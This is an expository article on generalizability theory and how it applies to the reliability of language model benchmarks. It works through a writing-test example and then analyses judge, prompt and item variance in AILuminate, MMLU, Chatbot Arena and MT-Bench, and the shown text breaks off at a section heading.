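# Generalizability Theory in the Evaluation of Language Models

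## Generalizability theory: separating the sources of error in a score

Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for estimating how much of a test score reflects the person or thing being tested and how much reflects the conditions of testing. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for tests and ratings of people, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2025. A benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models, gives each model one number, usually an average. That number can change even when the model stays the same. A second run may give a different score because models normally choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the wording of the instructions may also shift the score. When the answers are essays or conversations, the score also depends on who grades them. It can also depend on which of the many possible questions the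 benchmark includes.

A developer who sees one model two points ahead of another needs a separate figure for each of these sources of error to tell which could have produced the gap and to choose a remedy. Adding questions, for example, does little about disagreement among graders, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, points out.

### From one error term to several

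Classical test theory, the older approach, has only one such figure. It writes an observed score as

X = T + E

where T is the "true score" and E is random error. Reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X, that is, the share of the differences between people's scores that is real. The difficulty lies in E, which lumps together everything that can go wrong. A psychologist who gives the same test twice and correlates the results counts day-to-day changes as error, but not the choice of questions. One who gives two different tests on two different days counts both. Both psychologists call the result "reliability", and the second figure is almost always the lower one, according to NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education.

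Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, recast reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to a universe of observations. Their early papers dealt with one source of variation at a time. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended the theory to several at once, and in 1972 the three, with Nanda, published the full treatment as a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from that book, though it rested on work done mainly in the 1960s. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, still treat it as one of three prominent frameworks, alongside classical test theory and item response theory, which models the chance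 of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty.

The 1972 book begins by noting that a score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb's 1981 review, *Generalizability Theory*). The person making the decision would have been just as content with other questions, another examiner or another day. Ideally, that person would have the average over all acceptable observations, which the book calls the universe score. It replaces the true score of classical theory, but there is no single universe score, because it depends on which observations count as acceptable. Classical theory also requires interchangeable tests to be equally difficult, whereas generalizability theory requires only that the questions, raters and so on be random samples from the universe of acceptable observations.

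### Facets, designs and universes

An example from Gleser and colleagues, weighing a person, illustrates the vocabulary. The person is the *object of measurement*, which is what the score is meant to describe. The reading also depends on the time of day, the weighing machine and the observer. Each of these is a *facet*, a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could have been made. A reading taken at eleven in the morning by Nurse Thompson on the machine in Dr King's office uses one condition from each facet.

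A *crossed* design combines every condition with every other. If all students in a writing test write on all the tasks, and all raters mark every essay, the design is students × tasks × raters. If each task has its own raters, the raters are *nested* within tasks. Nesting gives each rater less work, but when a rater marks only one task, nobody can tell whether that rater is severe in general or only on that task.

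Generalizability theory distinguishes two universes. The *universe of admissible observations* contains all the conditions an investigator would accept, for example any essay task of a certain kind marked by any college instructor with a doctorate in English. The *universe of generalization* contains the conditions over which someone wants a conclusion to hold, and it may be narrower. A facet is *random* if its conditions stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. Someone who wants to know a person's typical weight treats the occasion as random, while someone who studies how weight changes from hour to hour must treat it as fixed. The choice depends on what the investigator wants to claim, not on the data.

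The analysis then has two steps. A *G study* (for generalizability) collects data under many conditions and estimates how much variance each source contributes. A *D study* (for decision) uses those estimates to predict the error of a planned measurement, such as one with more tasks and fewer raters.

### A writing test worked through

The standard teaching example, which uses invented numbers, comes from Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992). An investigator is designing a writing test. In her G study, a sample of students (p, for persons) write on a sample of tasks (t), and the same raters (r) mark every essay. Brennan calls the tasks "prompts", but they correspond to the questions in an AI benchmark, not to different wordings of an instruction.

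Any single mark is the overall average plus seven effects: one for the student, one for the task, one for the rater, one for each of the three pairings, and a remainder. As the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(r) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(tr) + σ²(ptr)

Each term on the right is a *variance component*. The two-letter terms are *interactions*, variance that arises because the effect of one source depends on another. The last term combines the three-way interaction with error from every source the study did not track.

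| Component | What it reflects | One task, one rater | Three tasks, two raters | Error in ranking | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | real differences between students | .25 | .25 | no | no |
| t | some tasks are harder | .06 | .06 ÷ 3 = .02 | no | yes |
| r | some raters are stricter | .02 | .02 ÷ 2 = .01 | no | yes |
| pt | students' order changes with the task | .15 | .15 ÷ 3 = .05 | yes | yes |
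| pr | students' order changes with the rater | .04 | .04 ÷ 2 = .02 | yes | yes |
| tr | raters' strictness changes with the task | .00 | .00 ÷ 6 = .00 | no | yes |
| ptr | everything else | .12 | .12 ÷ 6 = .02 | yes | yes |

The variance components for a single mark add up to .64, and real differences between students account for only 39 per cent of that. Tasks add more error than raters. Task difficulty has three times the variance of rater strictness (.06 against .02), and the variance from students ranking differently on different tasks is almost four times the variance from their ranking differently with different raters (.15 against .04).

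Suppose the test will have three tasks and two raters, and each student's score will be the average of the six marks. Averaging over n independent draws divides a variance by n. The D study therefore divides each component that contains t but not r by three, each that contains r but not t by two, and each that contains both by six. The component for students stays the same, because a student's own level is the same in all six marks.

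How much of the rest is error depends on the use of the scores. If only the ranking matters, a hard task does no harm, since it lowers every student's score equally and drops out of any comparison. The same goes for a strict rater. What remains is the *relative error variance*, made up of the interactions that involve students:

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/3 + σ²(pr)/2 + σ²(ptr)/6 = .05 + .02 + .02 = .09

If the level matters, as when students must reach a pass mark, a hard task can fail somebody who would have passed on an easier one. The *absolute error variance* therefore includes everything except the component for students:

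σ²(Δ) = .02 + .01 + .05 + .02 + .00 + .02 = .12

The square roots, .30 and .35, are the standard errors. Under the usual assumptions, a band of .35 on either side of a student's score contains the universe score about 68 per cent of the time.

Two coefficients put these errors in proportion. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences when only the ranking matters, and the *index of dependability* is the same share when the level matters too:

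Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)] = .25 / (.25 + .09) = .74

Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)] = .25 / (.25 + .12) = .68

Both are ratios, so the same amount of error gives a lower coefficient when the objects are closer together.

With the components in hand, the investigator can compare designs before running any of them. Twelve marks per student could come from six tasks and two raters or from three tasks and four raters. The first design gives a coefficient of .82 and the second .78, so adding tasks helps more than adding raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, which classical theory uses for lengthening a test, predicts .85 if the tasks are doubled. This is too high because the formula halves all of the error, although the same two raters would mark the new essays and would still have their leanings towards particular students. With one rater, the coefficient could never exceed .25 / (.25 + .04),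 or .86, however many tasks the students wrote. A benchmark with a single judge has the same kind of limit.

The coefficient also depends on how raters are assigned to tasks. If each of the three tasks had its own pair of raters, the coefficient would rise slightly, from .74 to .76, because raters' leanings towards particular students would average out over six raters instead of two.

### The same data with the tasks fixed

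In Brennan's example a second investigator takes over the same components but has no interest in other tasks. He would use these three every time and change only the raters, which makes tasks a fixed facet. The student-by-task interaction then changes sides. A student who happens to be good at these three tasks will be good at them in every repetition of the test, so the advantage belongs to what the test measures:

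σ²(τ) = σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/3 = .25 + .05 = .30

Here τ is the universe score. The relative error now includes only the parts that involve raters, .02 + .02 = .04, so the coefficient becomes .30 / (.30 + .04) = .88.

The figure went up because the claim is narrower. The investigator can now say only how the students would fare with other raters on these tasks, not how they would fare on different tasks. The marks and the students are the same, so the measurement is no more precise. At least one facet has to vary, because if both were fixed, every repetition would be identical and the error would be zero by definition.

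Benchmark questions can likewise be treated as fixed or random. A ranking that treats them as fixed shows which model does best on those questions. Most people who consult a mathematics benchmark want to know which model is better at mathematics, so for them the questions are a random facet and the lower coefficient is relevant.

### Estimating the components

The traditional estimates come from the analysis of variance, whose basic quantity is the mean square. The mean square for students is the variance of the students' averages multiplied by the number of marks behind each average. It contains the real differences between students but also some error, and under random sampling its expected value is

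σ²(ptr) + n_t σ²(pr) + n_r σ²(pt) + n_t n_r σ²(p)

with n_t tasks and n_r raters. The mean squares for the interactions contain the unwanted terms, so subtraction removes them:

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pt) − MS(pr) + MS(ptr)] / (n_t n_r)

An exercise in Brennan has 100 students, five tasks and six raters, with mean squares of 6.20, 1.60, .26 and .16. The variance component for students is (6.20 − 1.60 − .26 + .16) / 30 = .15. The last mean square is added back because the two subtractions remove it twice.

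The usual modern alternative is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. The analyst specifies a model with one random effect for each source of variance, and software searches for the variances that make the data most probable, adjusting for having estimated the overall average from the same data. The NCME slides do this with R's lmer() function. The two methods usually agree closely, except where subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. The 1972 book suggested replacing it with zero.

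Shavelson and Webb call the estimates of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory because they are unstable at ordinary sample sizes. The component for the objects of measurement, on which both coefficients depend, tends to be the least stable because its estimate uses the most mean squares. Its stability also depends on the number of objects. By Shavelson and Webb's formula, a study of ten objects would estimate this component with a standard error of about 47 per cent of the component, even if it measured each object perfectly. This is a serious problem for AI evaluation, where a study may compare only a handful of models.

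No method can separate components that the design has merged. The most common case is an interaction with only one observation in each cell. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in its only run. It may always answer that question correctly, which would be a real interaction between model and question, or it may succeed half the time and have been lucky. Distinguishing these possibilities requires *replicates*, which are repeated runs with everything held the same except random sampling.

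The distinction has practical consequences. If each model answers n_i questions n_k times, the relative error variance is

σ²(model × question) / n_i + σ²(replicate) / (n_i n_k)

Adding more questions shrinks both terms, but adding more runs per question shrinks only the second. An evaluator with one run per question knows only the sum of the two variances, and can use it to predict how much a longer benchmark would help, but not whether repeated runs would.

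A facet with a single condition is harder to notice because a facet that nobody varied doesn't appear in the results. If every model gets the same instruction wording, any advantage the wording gives one model becomes part of the apparent difference between models, and the coefficient comes out too high. The NCME slides list this as "the problem of one".

### From essay raters to language models

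The simplest way to extend generalizability theory from school tests to AI is to keep the students and replace the human raters with language models. In Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two human raters and seven language models, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked 120 essays. Thirty students had written the essays on four tasks from an American school examination in Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each of two types, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for the humans and .71 for the models, whose marks ranked the students less consistently. Whether the task was treated as fixed or random mattered more than whether the raters were humans or models. For a single model marking a single email-writing task, the coefficient was .65 with the task fixed and .29 with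 the task random. All seven models are now out of date, so the gap between .81 and .71 can't be used to judge current ones, but the effect of fixing the task does not depend on how good the raters are.

The second step replaces the student with a language model. The object of measurement is now usually a *system*, which is a model together with its settings. The essay tasks become *items*, the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark. The rater becomes a *judge*, which is either a language model that grades another model's output or a human grader. Two further facets have weaker counterparts in a school. One is the *prompt variant*, a different wording of the instructions around the same item that is supposed to measure the same thing. The other is the *replicate*. Its nearest equivalent is a student sitting the same examination twice, but a model started afresh, unlike the student, doesn't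 remember the first attempt.

The object of measurement can be something other than a system. Brennan mentions school evaluations in which whole classes are the objects and pupils form a facet. A study of judges can treat each response as the object and measure how consistently different judges mark it. The interpretation of variance depends on this choice. For example, differences in difficulty between items don't affect a ranking of systems that all answered the same items, but they are what a researcher needs to measure to sort the items by difficulty.

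Researchers in language model evaluation do not yet use the names of the coefficients consistently. Stanford AIMS Lab first defines the generalizability coefficient with the variance between items in the denominator. Brennan calls this version an index of dependability for a single item. Later in the same chapter, the lab uses the ranking version. Two published coefficients are comparable only if the same components count as error in both.

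A high coefficient shows only that the measurement is consistent. If every judge in a study gives higher marks to longer answers, the analysis will count the advantage of wordy systems as a real difference between systems.

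## One variance model on three benchmarks: AILuminate, MMLU and Chatbot Arena

The coefficients in the writing test describe how well a set of scores separates students. Many AI evaluations simply report one average, sometimes with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true value. Evaluators usually calculate the interval from the spread of scores across items. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that such intervals are too narrow because they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt, and that the problem gets worse as a benchmark grows. Messing fits one variance model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses.

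### Why more items cannot make up for a single judge

In Messing's model, each score is the sum of an overall average and effects for the item, the prompt variant, the judge and the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a language model's word choices. The sum also includes interactions between pairs of these, a term for effects specific to one exact combination, and a term for variation between replicates. Items and prompt variants are random facets, while judges and temperatures are fixed because an evaluator chooses them deliberately and seldom tries more than a few.

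Suppose an evaluation uses N items, V prompt variants, M judges and R replicates. Leaving aside the temperature terms, the variance of the average score is

σ²(i)/N + σ²(v)/V + σ²(j)/M + σ²(iv)/NV + σ²(ij)/NM + σ²(vj)/VM + σ²(c)/NVM + σ²(r)/NVMR

where i stands for items, v for prompt variants, j for judges, c for exact combinations and r for replicates. This is an absolute error variance, since it concerns the level of the score.

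Three of the terms do not contain N, so adding items does not reduce them. With one prompt and one judge, they add up to σ²(v) + σ²(j) + σ²(vj). A judge's leniency, for example, does not average out over more responses. The conventional interval still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it converges on the score that this judge and this prompt would give, which may differ from the score that other reasonable choices would give.

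Messing simulated this effect and measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals was 45 per cent with 20 items and 5 per cent with 2,000. Messing enlarged some of the effects to make each one visible, so the simulation shows the direction of the problem but not its usual size.

### AILuminate: three judges and 141 responses

For the safety benchmark, Messing took 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected responses from four systems: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three refusals dropped out, leaving 141 items, each a prompt and one response. Three other language models judged every response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight replicates. Of the 50,760 verdicts, 94 per cent were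 "safe".

| Component | Number it is divided by | Share of the variance of the average, linear model (%) | Same share, logit model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 43.8 | 70.7 |
| Item, within hazard category | 141 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| Item × judge | 423 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| Prompt × judge | 15 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| Hazard category | 141 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Prompt wording alone | 5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

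In the linear model, which gives the main results, the three judge terms together make up about 73 per cent of the variance of the average. For a single verdict, however, the judge accounts for only 0.8 per cent of the variance and replicate noise for 21 per cent. Averaging divides the replicate noise by 50,760 but the judge component only by three, so a source that adds little to the variance of one verdict can account for most of the error in the average.

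The full design has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which gives an interval of 3.7 points on either side of the safe rate. The published variance shares also imply the error of designs that Messing did not run. With one judge, one prompt and one run, the standard error on these 141 items would be about 3.9 points. Ten times as many items would lower it only to about 3.4, and adding more would barely reduce it further. Three judges with one prompt would cut the error of the single-judge design by 38 per cent at three times the cost, and three judges with three prompts would cut it by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. The full design's error is only 5 per cent lower still, at 120 times the cost. The extra prompts help even though wording alone has almost no effect, because the effect of wording differs from judge to judge.

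The figures describe Messing's panel of judges, not AILuminate's official grades, which come from a fixed ensemble of evaluator models. Messing lists MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, as an affiliation. The model treats the 141 responses as separate draws, although they answer only 36 prompts, and this probably understates how much the items matter. If responses to the same prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together, the benchmark has fewer independent items than the formula assumes.

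### A fixed panel or a sample of judges

The judge term is the largest component in the table and the hardest to interpret. Messing treats the judges as fixed, takes the average over the chosen panel as the target, and describes the judge term as sensitivity within that panel, "not variance over all possible judges". Yet the formula adds this term to the error. If the same three judges would grade every repetition of the test, their average leniency wouldn't change and so couldn't cause error, just as the fixed tasks couldn't in the writing test. Messing's interval is therefore too wide for a fixed panel. Without the judge term, it shrinks from 3.7 points on either side to about 2.8.

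The wider interval makes sense if the three judges stand for others that an evaluator might have used, which makes them a random facet. Messing divides the squared differences between judges by three, which is right for a complete set of judges. For a sample, the divisor should be two, which raises the judge term by half and widens the interval to about 4.1 points.

More seriously, the judge component becomes harder to estimate, because a variance estimated from three judges has only two degrees of freedom. Even in the ideal case, with normally distributed judge effects and no other error, the 95 per cent interval for the true variance runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate. If the other components are held at their estimated values, the judge component could account for between about a quarter and 98 per cent of the error.

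When Messing left out each judge in turn, the interaction between item and judge remained among the largest sources of variance in all three fits. One odd judge is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction. But this check doesn't address the judge's own share of the variance, and it provides little evidence about a fourth judge because each refit uses two of the same three judge models.

An appendix has better evidence on that point. Nine judges in three panels of three graded the same 24 items. The judge's own share was 40.6 per cent in a panel of leading closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), 3.7 per cent in a panel of open-weight models, and 1.3 per cent in a mixed panel of older ones. The interaction between item and judge was also largest among the leading models, at 25.5 per cent against 15.9 and 12.2. Messing concludes that weak judges can't explain the disagreement,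 which seems right. But the calculation with two degrees of freedom would also lead one to expect the judge's share to vary this much between panels. In the open-weight and mixed panels, most of the error came from the items, and it still would with 141 items. An evaluator who had started with either panel would have had reason to add items before adding judges.

Another doubt is that the linear model treats a rise in the safe rate from 94 to 96 per cent as equal to one from 50 to 52. Messing considers this adequate for rates between 30 and 70 per cent. Outside that range, where the safety data lie, he recommends a check with a logit model, which uses the logarithm of the odds, so that a small difference near 100 per cent counts for more. Under this model the judge remains the largest source of variance, and its share rises to 70.7 per cent.

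The interaction between item and judge, however, falls from 16.7 to 4.3 per cent. A generally stricter judge will give different verdicts mainly on borderline responses, because clearly safe ones will still be judged safe. In a linear model this unevenness appears as disagreement about particular items, whereas in a logit model it can be explained by general strictness. The evidence that these judges differ in strictness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disagree about which responses are unsafe.

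### MMLU: which prompts and which questions count

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing gave 200 of its questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and GPT-4o, using five prompt variants. Questions account for about 40 per cent of the variance of the average, the terms involving prompt wording for about 30 per cent, and overall differences between the three models for 25 per cent. Messing calculates that an evaluator should add questions before adding prompt variants.

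How much of the variance comes from questions and how much from wording depends on the statistical model. In the logit version, the share from wording alone rises from 14.7 to 35.7 per cent and becomes the largest, while the share from differences between items in the same category falls from 35.0 to 23.4 per cent. Messing writes that the same component dominates in both versions, which is true of AILuminate but not of MMLU.

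The prompt share also depends on which wordings belong to the universe of admissible observations. Messing allows variants to differ in word choice, sentence structure and framing, but they must share the task, the output format and the mode of reasoning. For example, a prompt that asks for step-by-step working is not a variant of one that asks for only a letter. No variant may be systematically better than the others. Messing notes that strict paraphrases should therefore give a smaller prompt component, and that prompts that also varied the output format should give a larger one.

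Investigators can apply the first part of the rule by reading the prompts. The last part requires looking at the scores, which is risky because an investigator who drops every wording that gives unusual results will always find that wording hardly matters. It is safer to write down the admissible set before collecting data and, if a prompt has to be excluded, to report the analysis with and without it. Whether to exclude a prompt also depends on who will use the result. A laboratory that always runs one carefully tested template can reasonably exclude a bad one, but the score then doesn't describe how the model performs for people who write their own instructions.

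Messing also compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times under one prompt used two-thirds of the calls on replicates, with little benefit. Asking each question once worked better until all 200 had been used, after which the error stopped falling. Adding prompt variants then reduced it further, to half the error of the repeated runs when the number of calls was large.

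The item share also depends on what the score should cover. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential questions similar to them. This is the choice between treating items as a fixed or a random facet. Messing's formula allows either, because an evaluator interested only in the exact questions can drop the item term. On MMLU that would remove about 40 per cent of the variance of the average.

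The NIST team tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The conventional interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Messing's complaint that conventional intervals are too narrow therefore applies to claims about other judges and prompts. For a claim about one fixed test under one fixed procedure, the intervals can be too wide.

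Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, the family to which Messing's logit check belongs. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, a set of language models averaged about 83 per cent. Results on word problems about simple tables varied more from question to question, while results on judging logical arguments varied more between attempts at the same question, so replicates would be more useful for the logic task. The NIST analysis can't replace Messing's because it has no separate terms for prompts or judges. But it requires the evaluator to name the target before calculating an interval, which is also necessary for Messing's judge term.

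Evaluations of AI agents have another possible facet, the harness, the software through which a model carries out its work. *Benchmarks as Software* found that changing only the harness lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks that has since reached version 4.0. A larger budget per task closed the gap.

### Chatbot Arena: coverage, accuracy and rankings

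Messing used human votes for a different kind of test, on 4,676 selected Chatbot Arena matches. Three judges scored both responses in each match from 1 to 5 under five prompt variants, which makes 15 combinations of judge and prompt. A combination agrees with the human vote if its scores give the same outcome, which can be a win for either response or a tie. Agreement averaged 38.9 per cent over all matches and combinations, and Messing took this as the true value.

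Two hypothetical analysts then estimated it from smaller samples. The first picked one combination at random and calculated the conventional 95 per cent interval. Its coverage fell from 93 per cent with 100 matches to just under 80 per cent with 2,000. The second used all 15 combinations and included prompt and judge variance in the interval, which kept coverage at 95 per cent or above.

The decline is real, and the formula correctly explains it. The second analyst's success is less impressive. The true value is defined as the average over the same 15 combinations that this analyst uses, so the only remaining error comes from the choice of matches. Because the interval also allows for new judges and prompts, it was almost certain to cover the true value. A fairer test would hold back some judges and check whether the interval covers their results too.

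Messing also reports that averaging raises the automatic verdicts' agreement with human ones from 67.0 to 74.9 per cent. This comparison excludes every match that either the person or the automatic method declared a tie, so the single judge and the average are scored on different sets of matches (1,363 and 1,171). Averaging may well help, but when ties count, agreement rises only from 40.5 to 41.6 per cent.

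Developers can also exploit this variance. Singh and colleagues documented that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before a launch and published only the best result. The highest of 27 equally good entries will score about two standard deviations above their average through luck alone. Messing estimates the expected gain at 45 points on the site's Elo scale with human votes, 56 if a single judge and prompt replaced the voters, and 32 with three judges and five prompts. Averaging over only judges or only prompts gave 46.

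Averaging made little difference to the ranking. Messing ranked 55 models with each automatic method and compared the results with the ranking from human votes on the same matches. The rank correlations were all between .86 and .91, too close to tell the methods apart. Much of the judge variance that matters for an average cancels out in a comparison, as rater strictness does in the writing test. Messing therefore recommends the relative error for rankings and the absolute error for safety thresholds. A judge's preference for one system doesn't cancel out, however, and Messing's model has no term for that interaction because it treats each response as an item without identifying the system that wrote it.

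## How many judges a benchmark needs: MT-Bench

A study can measure a judge's preference for particular systems only if every judge scores every system. Two studies did this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge normally marks from 1 to 10. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) finds that one judge may be too few, however many questions the benchmark contains. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of verdicts the same and has five judges take turns. The two designs differ largely because Anand treats judges as a random facet, while Zhu and colleagues treat them as a fixed one.

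### Search engines as objects of measurement

Researchers who evaluate search engines treated systems as the object of measurement long before anyone used judges to evaluate language models. Their benchmarks consist of documents, queries and human decisions about which documents are relevant. In *Test theory for assessing IR test collections*, Bodoff and Li (2007) used generalizability theory to estimate a benchmark's reliability before anyone built it, and to decide whether to add judges or queries. Urbano, Marrero and Martín (2013) returned to the subject in *On the measurement of test collection reliability*, and their work underlies gt4ireval, a software package for the analysis.

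The package's guide analyses 30 search systems and 50 queries. The variance components are .0028 for systems, .0281 for queries and .0102 for their interaction. Systems account for only 7 per cent of the variance of a single score, but with 50 queries the generalizability coefficient is .0028 / (.0028 + .0102/50), or .93. Reaching .95 would take 69 queries for this coefficient and 259 for the index of dependability. As Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2017) note in *EveTAR*, such a coefficient describes the ranking of the systems in the study, not the benchmark's general quality.

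In this analysis, adding enough queries can bring the coefficient arbitrarily close to 1, but only because the model has no term for the judges.

### Why more questions cannot raise the ceiling

Anand adds the missing term. Fourteen language models with three prompt configurations each made 42 systems. Nine judges marked their answers to questions from MT-Bench, from two other benchmarks (Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand chose because systems scored differently on it. The study collected about 350,000 verdicts, all on one general rubric with a scale from 0 to 5. The relative error variance is

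σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(r)/(n_i n_j n_r)

where s stands for systems, i for items, j for judges and r for replicates, which here are repeated verdicts by the same judge. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every term disappears except σ²(sj), and the coefficient approaches a ceiling of

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

The writing test had the same kind of limit, .86, when only one rater was used. A judge who likes one system's style tends to like it across questions, so a longer test only measures that preference more precisely.

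For MT-Bench the ceiling is .600, well below the conventional threshold of .8. Anand calculates that reaching .8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges. But the panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand prefers to interpret the results from the six judges that were current at the time. With only those judges, the ceiling rises to .798 and five judges would be enough to reach .8 with 30 questions. On the other three sets, a single current judge could exceed .8. Anand concludes that a single judge could not do so on MT-Bench, but the 95 per cent interval for the ceiling runs from .68 to .87, so it may be possible.

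The figure of 25 judges also depends heavily on the choice of 30 questions. The published variance components for MT-Bench are .044 for systems and .286 for the interaction between systems and items. With 30 questions, that interaction alone limits the coefficient to .044 / (.044 + .286/30), or .82, even with unlimited judges. Most of the 25 judges are therefore needed because the test is short. At MT-Bench's full length of 80 questions, the same components imply that about five judges would be enough. Anand's advice to spend on judges before items holds only once the test is reasonably long. Anand's own calculation of the best use of a fixed budget increases both, from 30 questions and four judges to 108 questions and ten judges.

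The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. More than half of the system variance on MT-Bench comes from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. When Anand treated the model itself as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from .600 to .404.

The same limit applies to human raters. In Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators rated the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 sentences. Removing one annotator changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases, and no number of sentences would bring the coefficient to .8. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 annotators would be enough to reach .8, but this is too optimistic. The mean square for systems (11.85) is smaller than that for the interaction between systems and annotators (20.25), so the usual subtraction gives a negative variance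 estimate for systems. The ratings therefore provide no evidence of a stable difference between systems that a larger panel could detect. Language models may even be better raters than humans in this respect. On a set of news summaries, Anand found that the interaction between raters and systems was .07 to .13 for language models and .34 for human experts, relative to the real differences between systems.

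### How the marking procedure changes the ceiling

Anand also scored the MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own procedure, which uses a different template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Some data is missing from this procedure, so the fair comparison uses only the systems, questions and judges that appear in both sets of scores.

| Procedure | Judges in the fit | Systems | Ceiling for one judge | Judges needed for .8 |
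|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 42 | .600 | 25 |
| General rubric, current judges only | 6 | 42 | .798 | 5 |
| General rubric, matched data | 8 | 38 | .623 | 18 |
| MT-Bench's own procedure, matched data | 8 | 38 | .798 | 3 |
| Choice between two answers, both orders | 4 | 11 | .986 | 1 |

The two figures of .798 come from different fits and agree by coincidence. One comes from better judges using the general rubric, and the other from a better procedure used by a panel that still included weaker judges. The study changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped. The better procedure adds no cost per verdict and makes more difference than several extra judges would. With MT-Bench's own procedure, two judges and 30 questions give a coefficient of .75, which a single judge would need 77 questions to reach.

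The last row of the table comes from a smaller experiment in which four judges chose between each system's answer and one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4o mini. The ceiling of .986 partly reflects the wide range of systems, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still between .954 and .974. Judges seem to agree much more about which of two answers is better than about what mark an answer deserves.

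But this procedure introduces a new facet, the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench, had already found that most judges favour the first answer. If every system goes first against the same baseline, the average advantage does not affect the ranking, but the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so evaluators still need to run both orders.

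### The smallest detectable difference

A coefficient depends on how far apart the systems are. Someone comparing two particular systems needs the *minimum detectable difference*, the gap at which a result becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level:

1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The formula includes a factor of two because both averages contain error. It omits σ²(s), the least stable component, so its result is more precise than the coefficient. The standard is lenient, because a test would miss a true difference of exactly this size about half the time.

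For one judge using the general rubric, the minimum detectable difference on MT-Bench is .63 points out of 5 with 30 questions and .54 with 80. Even with unlimited questions, it would still be about .47. Anand collected 17 improvements in MT-Bench scores from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median was .17, and all 17 were below the minimum detectable difference.

The 17 improvements could still be real, and the minimum is probably too high for them. It comes from the general rubric and the nine-judge panel, although switching to MT-Bench's own procedure lowers it only from .61 to .56 on the matched data. The formula also treats the two systems as unrelated, but a paper usually compares a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge is likely to treat such similar systems alike.

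If a paper claims only that one named judge prefers the new version, the judge is a fixed facet and σ²(sj) no longer counts as error. The minimum with 80 questions then falls to about .25, but more than half of the 17 improvements are still smaller than that.

Choosing between two answers has a similar limit despite its ceiling of .986. Anand's variance components imply that a single judge could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 9 percentage points in win rate, even with unlimited questions and both orders. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7 points. With 805 questions, the length of AlpacaEval 2, the interaction between systems and judges already makes up almost 90 per cent of the error variance, although Anand attributes the problem to the small number of questions rather than to the judge. A second judge would lower the smallest detectable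 difference from 9.8 to 7.1 points. One judge is enough to rank systems whose win rates range from 10 to 87 per cent, but not to separate systems with similar win rates.

### Five judges taking turns

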